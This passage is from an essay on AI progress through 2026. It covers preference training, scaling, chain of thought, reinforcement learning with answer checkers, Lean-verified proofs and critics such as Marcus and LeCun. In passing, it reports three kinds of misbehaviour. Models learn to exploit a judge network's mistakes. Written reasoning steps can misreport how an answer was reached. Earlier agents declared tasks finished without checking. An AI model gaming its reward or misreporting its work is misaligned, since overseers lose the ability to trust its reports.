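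GPT-3 was still awkward to use because it continued text and did not reliably follow instructions. Asked for a letter to a landlord about a leak, it might produce a list of similar requests, since such lists exist on the internet. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from early 2022, corrected this with preference training. People first wrote good answers to a range of requests, and GPT-3 trained on them. It then produced several answers to each new request, and people ranked them. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r such that:

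p(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two letters score 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from its earlier behaviour.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The smaller model was better at giving people what they had asked for, in a form they liked, even though it had not learned more about the world. For everyday writing, this advantage made up for the difference in size. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was a GPT-3.5 model with the same kind of training as InstructGPT.

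### How many inventions this took

Gates had asked how many more inventions AI would need. A reasonable count is four for writing fluently and passing AP Biology: the transformer, pretraining on unlabelled text, preference training, and the engineering needed to train at large scale. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 graphics processors for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The engineers had to split one network across thousands of chips, keep those chips supplied with data and recover whenever some failed.

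Another historian might count a different number of advances. Predicting the next word was an old idea, residual connections came from image recognition, and researchers had already tried preference training on simulated robots and video games, so a count of only new ideas could leave these out. Someone who included every improvement to the training procedure would count dozens.

"Only scale" describes the list poorly if it means making the recognition systems of 2017 bigger, because an ImageNet network with a thousand times more weights would still produce 1,000 scores for a picture. The design of the language network also mattered. In their 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues found that an older recurrent design predicted the early tokens of a passage about as well as a transformer but fell behind on later ones. The InstructGPT result shows that size cannot replace preference training.

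The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the best evidence for scale, because the model gained a major ability though its design hardly changed. None of the four inventions contains any biology or grammar. Gates was right that AI needed more inventions, but he expected an explicit store of knowledge, and none of the four is one.

### Will the text run out?

The 20-token rule can be used to estimate how much text a larger model needs. If computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, and D is 20 × N, a training run of 10²⁷ operations should have about 2.9 trillion weights and 58 trillion tokens. Transformer gives 10²⁷ as the size GPT-5 would have had in 2025 if OpenAI had kept making each release about a hundred times larger than the last. Under the rule, a hundred times more computation requires ten times more text, so the next model in that pattern would need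 about 580 trillion tokens.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing is about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets had kept growing at their earlier rate, developers would have run short within two generations of models. Developers can stretch the supply by repeating the same text up to about four times, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 works almost as well as using new text. They can also train on recordings and pictures, which contain information that nobody has written down, and on text written by other models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (December 2024) relays a report that Anthropic kept its large model Claude 3.5 Opus unreleased and used it to produce training data for the smaller Claude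 3.5 Sonnet. These methods don't remove the limit on human text, so any version of the view that depends on adding ever more of it will eventually fail, though nobody knows when.

### The doubts of 2024 and 2025

AI developers ran short of chips before they ran short of training text. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months, when the company also needed chips to serve its users. Understanding AI cites press reports that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which many people found underwhelming. GPT-5 followed that summer and used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5.

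In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

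This is a large majority of people who know the subject. However, the question was about AGI, and a respondent could consistently believe that scaling would lead to good essays and exam results but not to human-level intelligence. Most respondents were also outside the companies that train the largest models, so they could not see unreleased results, but they also had less financial interest in the answer.

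Gary Marcus has argued since 2022 that scaling laws are not laws. In a talk that R&D World quotes, he compares them to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, which eventually stopped holding. He is right that scaling laws are patterns in data with no deeper theory to guarantee them. He also took the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 as a sign that the pattern was fading, but later evidence is against him. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but then fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Pretraining had stalled, as the sceptics suspected, and then started to improve again. However, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has raised the possibility that the way the loss was measured produced the shape of the curve,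 and OpenAI admits that its test data are limited.

### Scale or better algorithms

Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now chief science officer of Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 he replied to Pachocki, partly with OpenAI's own figures. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the comparison, which uses scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

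| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which turned o1 and o3 into reasoning models. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet have nearly identical losses (a measure of prediction error) but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

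The table also partly supports Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both ordinary chat models, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. So better prediction helped, but in these models reinforcement learning helped more. Pachocki accepts part of this. He says one weakness of his measure is that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an interview that the two kinds of training support each other, because a better pretrained model makes fewer mistakes when it learns by trial and error.

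Kaplan also argues that most of the growth in ability in recent years came from algorithmic progress, meaning better designs and training methods. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the best of their kind. That is less than a tenth of what the old trend implied for GPT-5 a year earlier. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that "most" allows for exceptions among these models, and the largest may well have used more.

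Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's model with a sixth of the computation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the cause.

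Defenders of scale can answer that better algorithms are part of the same programme. Sutton advised looking for general methods that make good use of computing power, and a more efficient transformer is one such method. Many of the improvements are also worthwhile only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a made-up example in which a new design saves about 10% in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. A company that never trained large models would have little reason to adopt it.

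Finding better algorithms takes computing power too, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

Under the assumed exponents, doubling a company's research computation while keeping the same staff speeds up progress by 37%. Companies do behave as if experiments mattered. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although part of that money pays for serving customers. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

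The reply is a fair defence of what the AI companies have been doing, but it no longer supports the simple claim that enlarging a known design is enough. The remaining claim is that general learning methods with a great deal of computing power beat knowledge written in by hand, and the record since 2017 supports this well. But this claim is so broad that almost any new way of learning would count as a success for scale, including the reinforcement learning that separates o3 from GPT-4o. It also leaves open how many more such inventions AI needs.

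## The view that reasoning needs a mechanism of its own

A language model holds its knowledge as weights, and no single weight stores the fact that plants need water. Critics of deep learning have long argued that reasoning needs separately written facts and explicit rules of logic. Such a rule derives "a whale has lungs" from "every mammal has lungs" and "a whale is a mammal". It works just as well for a newly discovered animal, because it depends only on the form of the statements. Researchers call this approach symbolic AI, and they call systems that combine symbols with neural networks neurosymbolic.

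Gates had followed symbolic AI since high school. In the 2024 Next Big Idea Club interview *Bill Gates Says Superhuman AI May Be Closer Than You Think*, he recalls Shakey, a Stanford Research Institute robot that made a plan to move a ramp, go up it and grab some blocks. He adds that the rule-based systems people tried "just didn't capture the richness". He therefore knew the method's failures well when he told OpenAI's leaders that language models would need explicit logic. The case for it still looked strong because no other method had taught machines to read.

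### A boy finds a wallet

*If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* (2019), a chapter of *Rebooting AI* by Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, examines a scene from a children's novel by Laura Ingalls Wilder. Nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet full of money in the street and asks a Mr Thompson whether he has lost one. Thompson jumps, slaps his pocket and shouts that he has lost a wallet with $1,500 in it. He snatches the wallet, counts the money twice and says with relief that the boy has not stolen any.

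Why did Thompson slap his pocket? Any reader can answer, but Wilder does not give the reason. The reader has to supply a chain like this:

1. People usually carry their wallets in their pockets, so Thompson assumed that his was there.
2. People can drop things without noticing, so the boy's question gave him a reason to doubt it.
3. Money matters to people, and they hurry to check when they may have lost something important.
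4. A hand on the outside of a pocket can feel whether there is a wallet inside.

The knowledge also has to be flexible. If Almanzo had said he had found his grandmother's wallet, nobody would expect Thompson to jump. If a robber had taken Thompson's wallet at knifepoint, Thompson would already know it was gone.

Marcus and Davis tried Google's Talk to Books, which searched 100,000 books for sentences close in meaning to a question. When they asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of its 20 answers named Judas. When they changed "betrayed" to "sold out" and "pieces of silver" to "coins", none did. They also tried a leading reading program from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in November 2018, and it answered that Thompson had found the wallet. A 2019 article adapted from the book adds GPT-2's continuation of the story, in which Thompson spends hours fetching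 the money from a safe place where he had hidden it. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-2 had learned to associate wallets with safe places but had not kept track of the story's events. They made a similar criticism of deep learning in general, saying it had "miraculous perceptual abilities, but very little overall comprehension", a line quoted in JPT's *The AI Delusion*.

They wanted programs to build a cognitive model of a text, a structured record of its people, objects and events and how these relate. Earlier researchers had tried this. Roger Schank at Yale wrote "scripts" that listed what normally happens in situations such as a customer's visit to a restaurant. But understanding stories takes far more knowledge than a set of scripts can hold, and researchers gave up on collecting it all.

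The wallet example is still a good account of what reading requires, but it has not held up as a forecast. Current language models answer similar questions about newly written stories without having been given a list of facts about pockets. (Wilder's scene is no longer a fair test because the questions and answers have been online since 2019.) The mistake was to treat GPT-2's incoherence as a limit of the method. No single story explains why people put a hand on their pocket, but thousands of stories contain people who pat their pockets and go pale, so a model can learn the connection just by predicting text.

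### Cause and effect

The computer scientist Judea Pearl raised a more mathematical objection. In *The Book of Why* (2018), he and Dana Mackenzie separate three kinds of question: what usually goes with what, what would happen if somebody intervened, and what would have happened if the past had been different. Pearl complained that deep learning just fitted curves to data, which answers only the first kind.

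A hypothetical hospital illustrates the difference. Its doctors treat 1,000 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill, and give a drug mostly to the severely ill.

| Patients | With the drug | Recovered | Without the drug | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90% | 400 | 80% |
| Severe | 400 | 50% | 100 | 30% |
| All | 500 | 58% | 500 | 70% |

A program that learns only what goes with what would find that patients who took the drug recovered less often, 58% against 70%. Yet the drug helped in both groups. To predict what would happen if doctors gave it to everyone, the program has to weight each group by its share of all patients:

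p(recovery if everyone takes the drug) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%

p(recovery if nobody takes it) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%

This calculation is right only if the severity of the illness influenced who got the drug. If the drug instead works by making severe illness mild, and severity was recorded after treatment, then splitting the patients by severity would hide part of the drug's effect, and the totals might be the better guide. The numbers in the table could be the same in both cases, so working out which causes which requires knowledge from outside the data. Pearl wanted machines to hold that knowledge as an explicit diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

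Marcus made a similar point in a New Yorker article of December 2012. Deep learning, he wrote, lacked ways of representing causal relationships, such as the one between diseases and their symptoms, and had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". He quotes the article in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, from early 2026.

Pearl's mathematics correctly shows that passive observation supports only limited conclusions without further assumptions. But text contains more information than a table of patients, because it includes reports of experiments, in which somebody intervened, and explanations by people who already knew the causes. A network can learn from these that doctors choose treatments after seeing how ill a patient is. It can then apply Pearl's formula, which is also in the text. The mathematics does not rule out a network doing this reliably, but whether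 one does needs to be tested.

### Slow thought and metacognition

A related proposal concerned the process of thinking more than the form of the knowledge. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast, effortless thought (System 1), such as recognising a face, from slow, deliberate thought (System 2), such as multiplying 17 by 24. In a 2019 lecture, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, argued that deep learning was good at System 1 tasks and now had to take on System 2. He expected neural networks to learn deliberate thought, for instance by using attention to work with a few concepts at a time, and unlike Marcus he did not want to bring back hand-written rules.

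By 2024 Gates had come to a similar view. In the Next Big Idea Club interview, he said scaling had "probably two more turns of the crank" left, using video and artificially generated data, but he was more interested in metacognition, meaning thinking about how to approach a problem. A person does this by asking how much an answer matters, how to check it and which tools would help. He said the models of the time just computed one token after another, and he found it "mind-blowing that that works at all".

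Gates's example was Sudoku. The right digit for the top left square can depend on squares all over the grid. A model that fills in the grid in reading order has to choose that digit before it has worked out any others, so on a hard puzzle it goes wrong with its first move. He expected some progress within a year and a complete solution only later.

Marcus called the interview "a huge breath of fresh air" and agreed with Gates about metacognition. But he could not see how a system could reflect on its own thinking without explicit symbols to reflect on, because a network's weights mean nothing to anyone who inspects them. Bengio and Marcus had made opposite predictions about how machines would acquire deliberate thought, and both were tested over the next two years.

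### Writing out the steps

A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so it does the same amount of calculation before an easy word as before a hard one. If the next token has to be the answer to 47 × 36, the model must do all the arithmetic in one pass. If it can write out the steps first, it can produce 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, and then add them to get 1,692. Each intermediate result becomes part of the text, so the model can use it in later steps through attention.

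In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its working before it answers. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested this with PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, on word problems for schoolchildren. PaLM solved about 18% of the problems when given eight examples containing only questions and answers, and about 57% when the examples also showed the working. Its weights were the same in both cases. Models with fewer than about ten billion weights gained nothing, and often wrote fluent working that made no sense. Later that year, other researchers found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" was often enough, without any examples.

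Chain of thought removes the obstacle in Gates's Sudoku example, because a model can try a digit, follow the consequences, find a contradiction and go back before it gives an answer. But a model trained on ordinary text seldom does this unprompted. Published solutions usually leave out the false starts, so training on prediction alone gives it few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

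Models practiced reasoning through reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but disclosed little about its training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its training method in the paper *DeepSeek-R1*.

Take the problem "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and gives away 15. How many rolls are left?" The model writes several solutions to it, which differ because chance plays a part in the choice of each token. A simple checking program then compares each final answer with the known one, 81, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Four solutions are enough to show the method:

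| Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 15 = 81 | 81 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 12 + 8 = 20, 20 − 15 = 5 | 5 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 12 × 8 = 86, 86 − 15 = 71 | 71 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 12 × 8 = 96, 96 + 15 = 111 | 111 | 0 | −0.58 |

The advantage measures how much better a solution did than the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary, is 0.43. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make every token of the correct solution more likely and every token of the others less likely, in proportion to the advantage. If a single adjustable number decided between the correct solution and the wrong ones, and the correct one started with a 25% chance, one correction with a learning rate of 0.5 would raise that chance to 29%. The real method also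 limits how much one round can change the model and, like preference training, penalises drift. Training then continues with other problems.

If all the solutions to a problem are right, or all are wrong, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. The method also doesn't identify which step in a solution is wrong. The last solution in the table begins with a correct multiplication, but training makes that step less likely too. This does little harm over many thousands of problems, because correct steps appear more often in solutions that earn the reward.

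DeepSeek first applied this to a pretrained model without showing it any worked solutions written for the purpose. The model's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or 86.7% when the most common of 64 answers to each question was counted. Its working grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to stop, re-examine a step and try another approach, though nobody had programmed it to do so. The working was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek began training the released version with several thousand readable examples.

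Checking one's work is much of what Gates meant by metacognition, and the model learned to do it in the weights of a neural network, as Bengio had expected. DeepSeek's results also show how much depended on pretraining, since reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. A smaller model, with 32 billion weights, reached only 47.0% on AIME through its own trial and error. It reached 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it instead on solutions written by the large model.

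The checker is a symbolic part of this method, an ordinary program that follows exact rules. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning because models under training learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes. But the program checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches 81 through two errors that cancel out still receives the full reward.

### Whether the written steps do the work

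A model trained this way might write convincing steps that have little to do with how it gets its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, which found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely lowered the scores.

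In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) put faults into the working and had 13 models continue from there. An arithmetic error cut the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60%, so those models were using the steps. Superfluous steps lowered accuracy by at most 6%, and skipped steps lowered it by about 10% in small models. Large models lost much less accuracy from the arithmetic errors. They may detect a wrong step and correct it, or they may rely less on the steps and compute the answer elsewhere in the network. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who reads the working to find out what a model is doing. Size did not protect models completely, since mid-sized models still lost more than 5% from errors in converting units.

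A model's answer sometimes contradicts the reasoning it has written out. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes a case in which researchers at Arizona State University asked Google's Gemini whether the United States was founded in a leap year. Gemini wrote that 1776 was a leap year because it is divisible by 4 and is not a century year, then concluded that the country was founded in a normal year. When The Decoder's writer tried the same question on two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both answered correctly. Marcus points to a broader review from Caltech and Stanford that catalogues many other kinds of reasoning failure, including some by models marketed for their reasoning.

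An essay in MIT Technology Review is titled "Don't be fooled—LLMs don't reason". Whether that is true depends on what counts as reasoning. If every written step must faithfully record the process that produced the answer, the Northeastern and Berkeley experiment is strong evidence against the models. That standard would also count against people, who often reach a conclusion first and find their reasons later. If reasoning means combining facts to solve problems one has not seen solved, a model may be reasoning even when its written steps misreport how it reached the answer. The better test is then how well models solve new and difficult problems.

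### Puzzles with more and more moves

The most widely discussed test of this kind came from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Farajtabar and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles that they could make gradually harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

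Ordinary language models did better than reasoning models on easy puzzles with the same amount of computation, but the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain level of difficulty, both failed completely. As the reasoning models approached that level, they wrote less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Farajtabar and colleagues concluded that the models fail to use explicit algorithms (fixed procedures that guarantee the answer) and that they reason inconsistently.

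A sudden collapse does not by itself show that reasoning has broken down. Imagine a solver that understands the puzzle perfectly but slips on one move in a thousand:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a list without errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This solver is equally accurate throughout, yet a few extra disks take it from solving nearly every puzzle to solving almost none. Critics of the paper added other explanations. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told Ars Technica that the models might have run out of room for text, and that the puzzle was "not exactly a sensible way to apply LLMs". Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have solved them. He also found that models that failed to list the moves for 15 disks could write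 a short program that produced them.

Lack of room cannot explain why the models wrote less while they still had room. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, offered a better explanation: a model works out that the full list would take thousands of moves, then searches for a shortcut that doesn't exist instead of writing the list out. If he is right, the experiment measured the models' tendency to abandon long tasks as much as their ability to do them. But it did show that these models could not carry out a simple procedure for as long as necessary, which a cheap computer does easily.

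Defenders of the models often point out that people also make slips in long calculations. In Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Marcus replies that people sometimes forget to carry the one, but he does not want a general intelligence that does the same. This is a fair standard for a machine, and Lawsen's program meets it because the model works out the procedure and an ordinary computer carries it out exactly. Marcus has the same division of labour in mind when he argues for combining networks with symbols.

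### Proofs of open problems

A mathematical proof is an even harder test of long reasoning than a puzzle, because one false step can invalidate everything after it. Human referees struggle to check very long proofs. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, in hundreds of pages supported by large computer calculations. After years of work, the referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

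Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a programming language for such checks. It treats a proof as a program that takes evidence for the assumptions and returns evidence for the conclusion. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even needs evidence that each number is even, which is a whole number that equals it when doubled. If the two numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*, the proof takes *m* and *n* and returns *m* + *n*, because 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step of a proof from basic axioms. The kernel has no means of identifying interesting theorems or searching for proofs.

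A language model can supply what Lean lacks. As e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* explains, the model proposes a proof as code, and Lean tests each step and stops it at any false claim or gap. In 2026 AI models settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics:

| Announced in 2026 | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes, on the equations of fluid flow | Solved by OpenAI's models |
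| 26 October | Kakeya conjecture, on turning a needle in little space | Proved by OpenAI's model in every dimension |
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis, on how fast algorithms can be | Disproved by OpenAI's model |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers | Proved by Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude |

OpenAI used about 10,000 cooperating agents on Navier–Stokes, and they took less than four days. In early October, OpenAI also released more than 700 preliminary papers. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin wept when he found that they solved 16 problems he had worked on for years.

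The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the organisation that develops Lean reported that its checker had accepted the code and said it had "full confidence" in the proof. A system that made only one error per million lines would leave about 17 errors in a proof that long. With a checker, the model can find and repair each error, so mistakes no longer accumulate as they did in the Tower of Hanoi.

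The checker guarantees only what is written in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues compared the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof with the accompanying paper and found that the two did not correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Readers therefore cannot assume that the paper explains the proof that the checker certified.

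These proofs counter the old claim that deep learning has no way to perform long chains of inference, but it is still unclear how much of the reasoning the network did. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), written after the October release, Marcus asked whether the model had produced each proof in one go, with Lean only confirming it, or had gone back and forth with Lean. He is right that this matters, because in the first case the network did all the reasoning, while in the second it may have depended on thousands of corrections. OpenAI's report did not give enough detail for him to tell, and he allowed that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean.

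Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses the help Claude had. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had already formalized in Lean. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which led to little else.

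The comparison understates what is different this time. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that also writes prose and code. Lean and mathlib had existed for years without producing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the new element was the model's ability to search for one. But Marcus is right on the narrower point that success where every step can be checked does not show that a model reasons equally well where nothing can be checked.

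### Where the symbols ended up

By late 2026 Marcus was arguing that the AI companies had quietly adopted his position. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports an interview with Gustavo Entrala on 7 November in which Marcus said that nobody was simply enlarging language models any more, and that the companies were misleading the public. He argues that since late 2023 they have surrounded their models with conventional programming. He thinks they do not admit it because of pride, and because a simple story attracts money more easily.

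The conventional part is called a harness. It passes information to the model, carries out the actions the model requests and controls what the model is allowed to do. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The harness has more than 500,000 lines, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action, the program carries it out and the model continues. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, recalls that a model left alone for ten steps used to declare a task finished without checking anything, or forget the middle of a long job.

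The half a million lines of rules in the harness support Marcus, who wrote in 2022 that AI needed a hybrid and not deep learning or symbols alone. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that only the network matters. But the line count is little evidence of where the thinking happens, since it leaves out the model itself. The content of the rules is better evidence. The expert systems of the 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge as rules, whereas a harness's rules manage permissions, tools and memory, and the knowledge of the subject comes from the network. Marcus and Davis had also said in 2019 that reading would require explicit models of people, objects and events, but machines learned to read without anyone building those models by hand.

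In the talk that R&D World covers, Marcus goes beyond harnesses and argues that the mind has different parts that work in different ways, and that AI should be equally modular. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of molecules. AlphaFold shows how useful a specialised system can be, but it is much weaker evidence that general intelligence has to consist of such parts, because the most general systems so far are single large networks that use specialised tools as needed.

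Gates's 2024 prediction has proved more accurate than his earlier one about logic. He expected checking and planning to matter more than further scaling, and reasoning models soon gained more from reinforcement learning than GPT-4.5 had gained from extra pretraining. He was only partly right in expecting researchers to change "the underlying reasoning algorithm". Reasoning models still produce one token after another, but new training taught them to use those tokens for planning and checking.

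By August 2026, Gates had moved from asking whether machines could read to asking, in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, whether AI would make the world fairer or more unjust. In December, he wrote in *My open letter to Congress about AI* that AI is "the first technology that can think like a human" and that new models make fewer mistakes as researchers improve the models' ability to check their own work.

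That ability is still easiest to train where a program can check the answers. A company can generate millions of arithmetic problems or programming tasks and score the answers at almost no cost. No existing program can tell whether a diagnosis was wise or a negotiation went as well as it could have, and the outcome may not be known for months. In his article on the Riemann hypothesis, Marcus quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving it "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better". To improve at work like that, a model would have to learn from the results of its actions.

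## The view that machines need new ways to learn

A young lawyer gets better at negotiating contracts over a few years and perhaps a hundred deals, while a language model learns nearly everything before release, from more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Its weights then normally stay fixed. Several well-known researchers think this difference shows what AI still lacks, but they propose different remedies. Yann LeCun wants machines to learn from video and from acting. Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum and François Chollet want them to pick up new skills from a few examples. Richard Sutton, David Silver and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel want them to keep learning from experience for as long as they run.

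### What a child hears and what a model reads

Jill Gilkerson and colleagues put recorders on several hundred young American children for *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis* (2017). The children heard about 12,000 words a day from adults. At that rate a child hears about 57 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is nearly 200,000 times as many.

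The comparison leaves out everything a child takes in that isn't language. LeCun has estimated in talks that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Llama 3's text, at about four bytes per token, comes to half as much data as the child has had, and LeCun concludes that text is too limited a source. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how useful the data is, since one second of video is mostly the same as the next. Children born blind miss nearly all of this data and still learn to talk and reason, though they can touch, hear and act.

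Another objection is that a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped the brain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point to Patel in early 2026. As thezvi summarises it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, language models are blank slates in ways that people are not. Part of a model's training would then correspond to evolution rather than childhood. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into 750 million bytes, so evolution cannot have passed on anything like a library of facts. It could have passed on a brain that learns quickly from little. If it did, that would explain the gap, but it wouldn't answer the critics, who say that machines lack a design that learns quickly.

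### LeCun's world models

LeCun, whose early convolutional networks read handwritten digits, set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that works on it. The approach centres on a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. An animal with a good world model can predict what an action will do before risking it. LeCun thinks people acquire their world models mostly by watching and handling things, and that much of this knowledge is never written down because everybody has it.

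Predicting the next frame of a video is the obvious way to learn a world model, but it is harder than predicting the next token of text. A language model can give each token on a list a probability, such as 50% for "left" and 50% for "right", whereas nobody can list all possible frames. A network that has to produce one frame therefore averages the possible outcomes into a blur. Suppose a ball drops onto a peg and is equally likely to bounce left or right. One pixel on the left or one on the right will have brightness 1, and the other will have 0. If the network predicts a ball on the left, its squared error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1. If it predicts two grey half-balls, the error is always 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Training therefore favours the blurred prediction, even though that outcome never happens. It also pushes the network to model details that don't matter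 and that it cannot predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids predicting pixels. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, its features. A second encoder does the same for the part that is hidden or still to come. A third network, the predictor, then tries to get from the first list to the second:

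error = (predicted features − actual features)², added up over the list

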